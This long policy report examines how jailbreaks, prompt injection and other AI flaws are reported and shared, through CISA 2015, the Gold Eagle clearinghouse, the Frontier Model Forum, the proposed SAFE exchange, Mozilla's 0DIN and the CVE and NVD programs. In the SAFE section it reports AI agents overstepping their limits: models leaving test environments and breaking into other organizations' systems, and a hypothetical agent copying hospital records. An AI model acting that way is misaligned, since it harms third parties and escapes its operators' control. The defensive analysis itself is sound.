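The table gives a plain reading of the definitions for five kinds of report. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the two in the middle.

| Report | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
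|---|---|---|
| A bug lets outsiders run code on a model's servers | Yes | An ordinary security vulnerability |
| Hidden instructions make a bank's AI assistant leak customer data | Very likely | The attack breaches confidentiality |
| A prompt makes a chatbot write ransomware | Arguably | The output threatens other people's computers |
| A prompt makes a chatbot explain how to make a chemical weapon | Doubtful | The danger is not to a computer system |
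| A hiring model marks down one group | No | No attack and no breach of security |

The protection is therefore weakest for some of the jailbreaks that developers worry about most. A company can still share a chemical-weapons jailbreak with its competitors, and some do share this kind of information under private agreements, but it can't count on the Act to protect it if somebody sues.

Daniel is a little more generous, telling Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, heard more serious concerns from experts. In a November 2026 report described by Bureaucracy Times, the office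 notes that the Act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. It also relays the view that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to voluntarily share information about AI tools.

Fixing the definitions could delay the renewal. Before the first lapse, Lawfare (2025) argued that Congress should simply renew the Act, even though some people wanted it to cover more kinds of information. A House bill from the month the Act was first due to expire included small changes for AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), but the full House hadn't voted on it by October 2026. Daniel suggests renewing the Act as it stands for a medium term and using the time to update it. That seems sensible, because covering jailbreaks wouldn't help anyone while the Act was lapsed.

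The Act protects companies that monitor their own systems and people who share information about threats. Even with new definitions, it wouldn't give outside researchers permission to test a company's chatbot, so they would still need a safe harbor from each developer before looking for flaws.

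## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI

The government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in six weeks, while plans for the AI-ISAC got no further than a memo. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws in ordinary software. AI tools now find these flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

### What the order covers

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with voluntary participation from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse must coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same code. It must also find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of patches.

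The order refers only to "software vulnerabilities". Neither it nor the White House's launch announcement mentions jailbreaks, biased output or any other flaw in a model's behavior. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a way to handle "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", but that phrase refers to how people find flaws and doesn't extend the program to flaws in models. Section 3 of the order does concern AI models, but it deals with their hacking ability.

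A bug in model-serving software would still qualify. Gold Eagle is designed for flaws that somebody can patch and everyone else can fix by installing the patch. This rarely works for jailbreaks, although they arguably qualify too, since a model is also software.

### The launch

On July 14, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon were involved, along with "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies that the announcement doesn't name. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists Anthropic as an expected participant. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that officials also planned to use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws, a month after forcing the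 company to take its Mythos models offline.

The government could move quickly partly because it reused what it had. The White House said Gold Eagle relied on "existing authorities and resources", so it needed no new law and apparently had no new budget. Carnegie Mellon's SEI helped build the intake system, and reports arrive through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already used to handle vulnerability reports.

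In July, a senior White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would triage, prioritize and fix flaws. CISA's August 14 fact sheet, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, describes Gold Eagle much more narrowly, as "a software capability" that takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software sorts the reports and the engineers work on the most important ones.

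### One bug from report to patch

Suppose an AI company's model finds a memory bug in a free image library maintained by two volunteers. A hospital's scanning software and hundreds of other products include the library. The table shows how the bug would move through Gold Eagle, based on what officials have said.

| Step | What officials have described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Participants avoid duplicating searches | How they learn what others are scanning |
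| Report | The company submits the bug through VINCE | Whether VINCE-NT has taken over this job |
| Validation | Software checks the report and removes duplicates | Who checks the software's verdict |
| Ranking | Government and industry engineers set priorities | Who they are and what criteria they use |
| Disclosure | CERT/CC may contact the volunteers | Who sees the bug before then |
| Patch | Engineers help fix the bug | Whether they write code or only give advice |
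| Distribution | A secure system informs affected organizations | Whether the system is finished and who can use it |
| Installation | The hospital decides whether to install the patch | Whether anyone follows up |

Gold Eagle takes reports through VINCE. CISA also tells people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This makes reporting confusing, since a researcher who finds a bug herself and confirms it with an AI tool may not know which kind of report she has. It is also unclear whether Gold Eagle has moved to VINCE-NT, as CISA's own cases have.

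The volunteers may never hear about the bug from Gold Eagle. Paul Ruggiero of the SEI told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to rank reports before delivering them to CERT/CC for "potential" coordinated disclosure. A low-ranked bug could presumably go unreported to the volunteers unless the AI company contacts them directly.

Distribution is difficult because every company that hears about a bug before its patch is ready could leak it. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to prevent this. CISA's own record is a concern because keys to its accounts on Amazon's cloud service sat in a public GitHub repository for six months, according to Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, a critique by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris.

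A patch protects the hospital only after someone installs it. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install patches, but those orders generally don't apply to private organizations.

### More flaws than people to fix them

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI models have found in other people's software. Around when Gold Eagle launched, Moussouris counted 97 patched flaws out of nearly 1,600 valid ones Anthropic had reported, or about 6 percent. By November, a VulnCheck review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of that total was marked as fixed.

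The number of fixes therefore rose by 120 in about four months, or 30 a month, while the number of unfixed flaws roughly tripled. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 unfixed flaws would take more than 13 years. The actual time is probably shorter, since the two counts may not use the same categories and the ledger can miss fixes. Moussouris complained that Anthropic's dashboard had been stuck at 27 fixes since May 22. But delays in recording fixes seem unlikely to explain such a large gap between fixed and unfixed flaws.

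Finding a flaw has become easy, but somebody still has to understand it, change the code without breaking the products that depend on it, and release a new version. Attackers may exploit the flaw before then. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits.

Gold Eagle could save the two volunteers time by sending them one report instead of five copies, and it could lend them engineers. But if it mostly finds and validates more flaws, it will lengthen their backlog. The order's grant provision does little about this because it directed the White House budget office to look for money for AI vulnerability *detection*. The order also expanded hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal program, but didn't assign any of them to the clearinghouse. Moussouris would rather see governments fund open-source maintainers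 and consider making commercial vendors legally liable for flaws.

Most flaws will have to wait, so ranking them is important. Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August. Moussouris doubts that a central office can set one patching order that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She points out that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on security updates depend on the organization.

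Still, the government knows things a hospital doesn't, such as which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting. Gold Eagle could pass on that information and let the hospital rank its own patches.

### Whether the government should run a clearinghouse

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was "no need for the government to step in here", because companies were already doing a great job. He pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities before the Trump administration cut its staff and froze many of its partnerships. He wants the government to rebuild CISA instead. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at DHS, also questioned why officials had created a new clearinghouse rather than giving existing bodies more resources.

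The Linux Foundation, the security firm Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat all started industry projects in the weeks around Gold Eagle's launch. Moussouris notes that Gold Eagle overlaps with all three, even though it is meant to reduce duplication.

CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and doesn't replace them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. That may reassure the people running the industry projects, but it doesn't explain why the government needed a separate program.

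Other critics thought Gold Eagle could be useful if it kept its aims modest. Moussouris said that validating reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. But he expects most people who find flaws to go to the software's maintainers first, and to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination.

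That limits how much duplicate scanning the clearinghouse can prevent. It can stop two participants from searching the same library, but outside researchers will keep scanning whatever they choose. Moussouris thinks a more realistic aim is to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

Lorenc and Moussouris disagree about validation. Lorenc considers the worry about false reports a bit outdated, because organizations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at recognizing real flaws. Moussouris replies, in effect, that people still do most of the validation, even at Anthropic. The quality of reports probably depends on who sends them, and a company with a skilled security team may send few false ones.

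CERT/CC would have to handle every report the software lets through, and Moussouris says CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts. Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months for review. A delay of months could last longer than CERT/CC's usual 45-day embargo. Ruggiero's description of VINCE suggests that the SEI is counting on automation to keep the queue manageable, and he didn't mention more analysts.

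Companies also have to be willing to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO there was little detail on how the law would protect a company that voluntarily reported a flaw, especially one with no fix. A senior White House official acknowledged at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which could lapse again on December 11. Banks and utilities, which Gold Eagle needs as participants, are among the industries asking for a long renewal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

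If the Act does lapse, Wiley's lawyers suggest that the contracts governing participation could offer some protection instead.

### Who is in charge

The order put the Treasury in charge, and The Record reported at the launch that Gold Eagle was housed there. One reason may be that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris objects that vulnerability coordination depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades. The Treasury has neither those relationships nor experience with this work.

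This could affect which flaws get fixed first when agencies disagree, since the Treasury has more reason to worry about a bank than about a water utility. It may matter less to the person reporting a bug, who will probably deal with CERT/CC anyway.

SC Media noted in July that the administration hadn't said which agency would oversee daily operations. In August, CISA joined the Treasury in presenting the software (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). By September, Wiley's lawyers were describing the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. The Treasury doesn't appear to have formally handed over the lead, so the arrangement may have changed in practice without a new order.

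CISA has also lost its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who planned to start a new job in November after nearly six years at the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). There is no indication that her departure was related to Gold Eagle.

It isn't clear how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many patches it has helped produce, how many people work on it or what it costs. The White House's statement in July that intake had begun is still the best public evidence that it is operating. Moussouris advised officials to record, before the program started, how many flaws people were fixing, how long patches took and how often bugs came back. Without those figures, officials would have trouble showing that Gold Eagle had made software safer, even if it handled many reports.

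### An agency that also exploits flaws

The order requires the Treasury to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, when forming the clearinghouse. The NSA helps defend US government systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, sometimes by exploiting software flaws. A flaw is most useful for spying before anyone has patched it. If the image library also runs on a foreign government's computers, the NSA might have reason to want the patch delayed.

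There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a patch or exploited a flaw reported to Gold Eagle. The order gives the NSA a consulting role and no explicit power to hold anything back, but it doesn't specify whether NSA staff can see reports before the maintainers have a fix. It also isn't clear whether flaws sent to Gold Eagle go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

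The problem isn't entirely new, since CERT/CC's policy already allows it to share unpublished flaws with its sponsors. But Gold Eagle could greatly increase the number of flaws involved, and it gives the Pentagon a formal role.

Section 3 of the order adds to the concern. The NSA's director decides which AI models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The government could use that time to find flaws, then either warn the maintainers or keep the flaws to itself. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on use, but these seem intended mainly to protect the model's developer.

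A volunteer in another country might reasonably hesitate to report an unfixed bug to a program with these connections. Officials could reduce this suspicion by promising in writing that every valid report will reach the software's maintainers by a fixed date, even if the NSA would prefer otherwise.

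## Exchanges run by AI companies and their associations

AI companies can also warn each other about flaws without going through the government. Six of them signed a private agreement to do so in 2025, and in 2026 a much larger group proposed an exchange for incidents involving AI agents. Both arrangements rely on competitors helping each other. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, avoids relying on competitors by buying reports from outside researchers, but it then has to earn money from those reports.

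### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit that several leading AI developers set up in July 2023. On March 28, 2025, it announced that all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI models. The forum still had the same members when its executive director testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026).

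The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as a group trying to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the main purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety. Members would therefore probably have little interest in a jailbreak for writing violent stories, and even less in a biased hiring model.

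Sharing is voluntary. A company that receives a report may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the nine permitted uses, which include testing the company's own models, blocking known attacks and generating training data to close a known gap. If Anthropic shared a jailbreak, Google could test it on Gemini but presumably couldn't use Claude's failure in an advertisement.

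The forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the forum would enforce it. It also isn't clear how long a member must keep a report secret or what happens if the member leaks it. The commenter still sees promise in the forum, because a company's lawyers might let it share sensitive research with other developers even if they would never let it publish that research.

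The forum has given two specific examples of its work, both from before the agreement took effect. It briefed researchers at other member companies on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse of its products. This material was already public, though the briefings probably saved the recipients some time.

In February 2026 the forum reported that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements". It doesn't appear to have published the number of reports, how quickly they reached other members,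 or any case in which one company's warning led another to fix a flaw.

The channel is best known for its use against distillation (copying a model by training on its answers), which has little to do with jailbreaks. *Frontier Model Forum*, an article on business risk, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to stop Chinese companies from copying their models this way. The three companies shared their methods of detecting distillation. Cooperation is easy in this case because all three lose business when an outsider copies their models.

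### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July 2026, has a broader membership. By August 4 it had more than 120 member organizations, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. That day the alliance and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it.

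SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, mainly those in which an AI agent does something it has no permission to do. Suppose a company learns at noon on a Friday that its agent, which was supposed to test a practice network, got out and copied patient records from a real hospital. Under the draft, the company would have to tell the hospital as soon as possible and notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, by noon on Monday. It would have to send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, by Thursday. It would also have to publish its preliminary findings within 30 days of the incident and report on repairs within 90.

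The company would still have to report the incident even if the agent had thought the hospital was part of the test. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Members would also have to keep the agent's prompts, action logs, and details of its permissions and credentials. SAFE's analysts would look for the same failure in other cases and recommend ways to prevent it.

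Cybersecurity Dive reports that the publication deadline would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company could probably cite one of these to delay publication in most incidents. There is a reason for some flexibility, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause. SAFE's shorter deadlines apply only to initial facts.

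In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that near misses would be the most valuable reports. Breaches make the news, but nobody publishes anything about an agent that attempts one, is blocked by a security control and gives up. Another company may be running a similar agent with weaker controls, where the same attempt could succeed.

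NVIDIA's Justin Boitano compared SAFE to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared the software that controls an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. His analogy combines two separate systems. Flight recorders help investigators at other agencies explain crashes, while NASA's system mostly receives voluntary accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other aviation workers. Pilots have a good reason to report because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations they report promptly. SAFE has no formal safe harbor. Its organizers are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing, and NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

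That may be partly because some of the companies most affected weren't involved. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent when the alliance launched. OpenAI and Anthropic still weren't members when it published the SAFE draft. Models from both companies had recently left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Hugging Face, one of the organizations OpenAI's models broke into, later helped write the draft. Even if SAFE had existed at the time and Hugging Face had joined, it would not have been entitled to a report from OpenAI, because OpenAI wasn't a member.

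To stop any company from controlling the findings, the organizers want an independent governing body with people from across the AI industry. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) also rules out control by any one segment of the industry and promises equal treatment of open and proprietary systems. Government agencies could observe the work but not control it. The principle is sensible, and it will matter who picks the analysts. Several of the companies that wrote the draft make security products or agent software, so they could benefit if SAFE recommended controls like their own.

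SAFE doesn't seem to have moved beyond the draft. *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance's main web page, still listed SAFE as the current request for comments in early September 2026, and there is no public sign that it has since opened or accepted a report.

### Mozilla's 0DIN

0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, pays researchers $500 to $15,000 for flaws in widely used generative AI, whichever company made it. A jailbreak could earn up to $5,000, depending on severity. A researcher can send a short summary first, and 0DIN aims to tell her within three business days whether the flaw qualifies and roughly what it would pay. She then submits the details, which 0DIN tries to validate within two weeks.

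#### When vendors hear about a flaw

In its terms, updated on October 2, 2026, 0DIN promises to contact the vendor only after agreeing on a contract with the researcher. The vendor could therefore wait more than two weeks to hear about an urgent jailbreak. If the researcher turns down the offer, the terms don't commit 0DIN to telling the vendor at all. The researcher must keep the details confidential during the two-week validation period, but can report the flaw independently afterward.

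0DIN looks for a security contact on the vendor's website. If it can't find one, it tries five generic email addresses, such as "security" and "support". The email contains an overview, and the vendor has to ask for the full report. Guessing addresses may be all anyone can do when a vendor lists no contact. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent had no disclosure channel. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI risks in their policies, and many of the policies excluded jailbreaks.

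0DIN's publication rules depend on where the flaw is. For a flaw in an application built on a model, 0DIN tries to contact the vendor three times over two weeks and publishes within 30 days if nobody answers. A vendor that answers gets up to 120 days to fix the flaw. 0DIN sets no deadline for flaws in models themselves and publishes them once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

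An open-ended embargo makes some sense for jailbreaks, which may never have a complete fix. But a model developer faces no public deadline if it ignores 0DIN's email, even though a small application company would. The rule is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because old copies stay in use.

#### What 0DIN sells

0DIN earns money from reports while they are still secret. *ODIN Product Launch* (Figueroa, 2025) announced, in July 2025, a feed of attack techniques from the bounty program and 0DIN's own research, and a scanner that runs those techniques against a customer's AI system. Free users of the feed can see summary data about each report, but need a paid plan to see the working prompts and the models' answers, according to 0DIN's description of the service.

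A version of the scanner is free and open source, so small companies can test their products without a subscription. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* argues that keeping the tools private would make 0DIN slightly stronger and the rest of the internet weaker. The paid version adds nearly 500 tests based on flaws that 0DIN hasn't yet disclosed.

0DIN's *Public Disclosures* counts 92 public reports and 796 hidden ones, about 90 percent of the total. The same page offers customers "hundreds of days of early access". This creates a conflict of interest, because 0DIN alone decides when to publish a model flaw, and publishing it makes it less valuable to customers. There is no evidence that 0DIN has held back a report to make money, and many of the hidden flaws may still work. An outside reviewer with the power to order publication would make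 the arrangement easier to trust.

Early access also gives more people working jailbreaks before developers have fixed them. But a startup that builds on someone else's model might never receive a warning from the developer, and a subscription lets it test its own product. It isn't clear whether sales cover the bounties or how much Mozilla contributes.

### Why warn a competitor?

0DIN pays people for reports, and its terms exclude anyone who works for the affected vendor. Flaws that a company's own staff find will reach other developers only if the company decides to share them. To share a flaw, the company needs someone to write the report and a lawyer to approve it. It also gives up any advantage it had from being the only one with a defense, and a competitor gets the benefit.

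Suppose companies A and B have each found a flaw that affects both of their models. Sharing a report loses the sender 2 points, in staff time and lost advantage, and gains the receiver 5. These numbers are illustrative. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 2 by sharing and nothing by withholding. A is better off withholding either way, and so is B, so they both end up with 0 when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

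The result changes if A has its own reasons to want B's model fixed. A terrorist attack planned with B's chatbot could also subject A to new regulations and frighten its customers. If preventing that is worth 3 points to A, then A gains 1 point more by sharing than by withholding, whatever B does. This helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum concentrates on weapons and serious cyberattacks. A has much less reason to warn B about an embarrassing flaw that customers will blame only on B.

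#### Repeated dealings

Companies that expect to keep finding flaws can also make sharing conditional, with each sharing until the other withholds and then stopping for good. If there is always a probability *p* of another round, continued sharing is worth 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*). Withholding brings 5 once and nothing afterward. Sharing is therefore at least as good when 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5, which means the chance of another round is at least 40 percent (*p* ≥ 0.4).

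That assumes each company can tell when the other is withholding something. If B notices only one time in four, A saves 2 points by withholding and loses its future gains only if B notices, so the chance of another exchange must rise to about 73 percent for sharing to remain worthwhile. Withheld jailbreaks are very hard to detect because a company that keeps one to itself looks the same as a company that didn't find any.

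SAFE would find it easier to get reports of agents breaking into other organizations, because the victim may discover the break-in and complain. Reports of near misses, which Krell considers the most valuable, are the easiest to withhold because near misses usually have no victim.

#### Membership rules

An association can change the payoffs by punishing members who withhold reports. If it always catches them, any penalty above 2 points makes sharing the better choice in every case. If it catches only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 8 points. The penalty could be a fine, but losing access to other members' reports is more realistic. SAFE's rule about preserving evidence could help the association detect withholding, since an investigator could check later what a member had known.

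The threat of expulsion works only on a company that needs the other members' reports. Attacks that beat the most resistant models tend to work on weaker ones, and the reverse is much less common. Suppose A has the stronger model, so B's reports are worth only 1 point to it instead of 5. If both share, A loses a point every round. More rounds only add to the loss, so A would be better off expelled. A company in A's position needs another reason to take part, such as a legal duty or fear of a disaster that hurts the whole industry.

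This may be why developers seem to share so little, but it doesn't show that the forum's members are holding back. They may value each other's reports more than is assumed in these numbers, and their researchers may simply want to prevent harm.

### Who belongs and who sees the reports

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (draft) | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Six large American developers | Developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, researchers and others | Eligible researchers with no ties to Mozilla or the affected vendor |
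| Who gets private information | Members | SAFE, with notices to affected organizations | Vendors that ask for it and paying customers |
| What others get | General publications | Recommendations and some incident reports | Model flaws that 0DIN considers mitigated, and application flaws after a deadline |

Five of the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak notice belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X do not. A jailbreak that Anthropic shares through the forum could reach Google and Meta while Mistral AI's model remains exposed. The forum announced that the exchange was restricted to members, so a company that receives a report there may not be free to pass it on. Anthropic could presumably still warn Mistral AI about a jailbreak that Anthropic itself discovered.

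The forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. It hasn't named any or published criteria for choosing them. Chinese developers seem unlikely candidates because three members have used the channel against Chinese companies that copy their models. Open-weight developers aren't excluded as a group, since Meta, which released the Llama models, is a member. But the many companies that build products on Llama aren't members, and they depend on Meta to pass the information on.

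SAFE would be open to a much wider group. NVIDIA's August announcement lists Microsoft and Mistral AI among the alliance members contributing tools, so SAFE might reach at least one developer that the forum doesn't. The organizers promise to treat open and proprietary systems equally, but that doesn't settle whether a Chinese developer could join. Non-members harmed by an incident should still get a notice, and anyone could use any guidance SAFE published.

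0DIN is arguably the most neutral about whose flaws it handles. Its tests cover models from Alibaba, and nothing in its terms stops it from emailing DeepSeek. It bars researchers in countries such as Iran and North Korea but doesn't name China among them. A vendor can receive the full report on its own product without joining or paying, while the product's users have to subscribe or wait.

The Frontier Model Forum defends keeping the group small by arguing that companies share candidly only when they trust the recipients. It says sharing becomes much less valuable if companies fear it will lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A small group also connects the right specialists and spares them reports that don't concern their work. SAFE's draft is stricter, stating that "trust is not a security control" and that companies should earn trust through shared evidence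 and improvements others can check.

The forum has a good case for secrecy when a prompt produces instructions for a nerve agent, because each additional recipient could leak it. The case is much weaker for an ordinary jailbreak. Secrecy also does little good if the same prompt works on a nonmember's chatbot, because an attacker can use that one instead. The forum could keep the dangerous details among its members and still ask CERT/CC to tell an outside developer which of its models needs testing.

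## Who pays for shared security bodies: CVE, the NVD and MS-ISAC

A few AI companies can pay for an exchange that serves only themselves. A coordinator that warns every affected developer is harder to fund, because most of the people it helps would benefit whether or not they paid.

Three older bodies in ordinary computer security have the same funding problem. All three relied on money from CISA, and since 2024 each has lost that money or come close to losing it. The CVE program assigns ID numbers to software vulnerabilities, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to the CVE records, and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments.

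### The CVE contract

The US government has always paid for the CVE program, which MITRE runs. Before the program began in 1999, the same flaw could have a different name in every security product, and defenders had to compare descriptions to work out whether two warnings were about the same flaw. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek (2025), in *CVE at a Crossroads*, credit the program with giving each flaw one name that everyone uses.

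In mid-April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would soon expire. The website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have added no new records after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute.

CISA and MITRE explained the scare differently. Hartman, a senior CISA official at the time, said there was "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". MITRE said CISA had "identified incremental funding", according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA's version is plausible, since Leiserson and colleagues also blame administrative delays. But the program had one sponsor and no reserves, so an administrative delay could have stopped it just as a budget cut would.

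#### The alternatives

The scare drew attention to several alternatives, some already under way. Members of the CVE board had formed the CVE Foundation in August 2024, partly because they couldn't get basic information about the program, and announced it after the scare. The Record reports that the foundation wanted to move CVE to an international nonprofit with several sources of funding.

The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025 to meet a requirement in a 2022 directive. The database uses CVE identifiers as its index, so it supplements the American program rather than replacing it.

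GCVE, a system run by a computer security center in Luxembourg, is more independent. Organizations that join can issue their own identifiers without permission from a central office, so GCVE could carry on if the US program stopped. But two organizations may number the same flaw separately, and Leiserson and colleagues think this gives up CVE's greatest benefit. Duplicate numbering would be an even bigger problem for jailbreaks, which come in many slightly different versions.

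#### The present arrangement

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. In January 2026 the CVE board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the program used to compete for CISA's leftover money but now had a protected place in the agency's budget. The foundation was reconsidering its plans as a result.

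Outsiders can't easily check how stable the new arrangement is. MITRE has refused to show the contract to a board member who repeatedly asked for it, and the contract's price and length don't appear to be public. The 24-member board can only advise, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

Some members of Congress wanted to write CISA's role into law through an amendment to the annual defense bill (Nextgov, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). The amendment didn't get a vote on the House floor, according to Government Executive's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

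The CVE program's funding is more secure, but questions remain about how well the program works. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Experts were skeptical, partly because CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement (Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

### The NVD backlog

A new CVE record may contain little more than a number and a short description. Contract analysts at NIST add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products in a format that security software can read. NIST calls this work enrichment.

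Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces this to two problems that coincided. One was that NIST's contractor had become ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses after a larger company bought it in 2021. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement, but they didn't have a new contract until May 2024 or a fully trained team until November.

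The NVD also had a funding problem. CISA gave it nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of its funding, but didn't renew that support the next year. The NIST division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more, citing other priorities.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have meant processing about 6,200 vulnerabilities a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

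#### Analyzing only the priorities

NIST (2026) puts more weight on the rising number of submissions. They rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year before. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

Since April 15, 2026, NIST has enriched only the records it considers priorities, such as those for critical software. It still lists the others, and users can email NIST to request an analysis of them. NIST also moved the backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which shortened the queue without anyone analyzing them.

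Both explanations are partly right. A gradual rise in submissions can't explain why the work nearly stopped in one month. But the inspector general estimates that even a full, trained team could have processed only about 5,300 vulnerabilities a month, too few to meet the September deadline.

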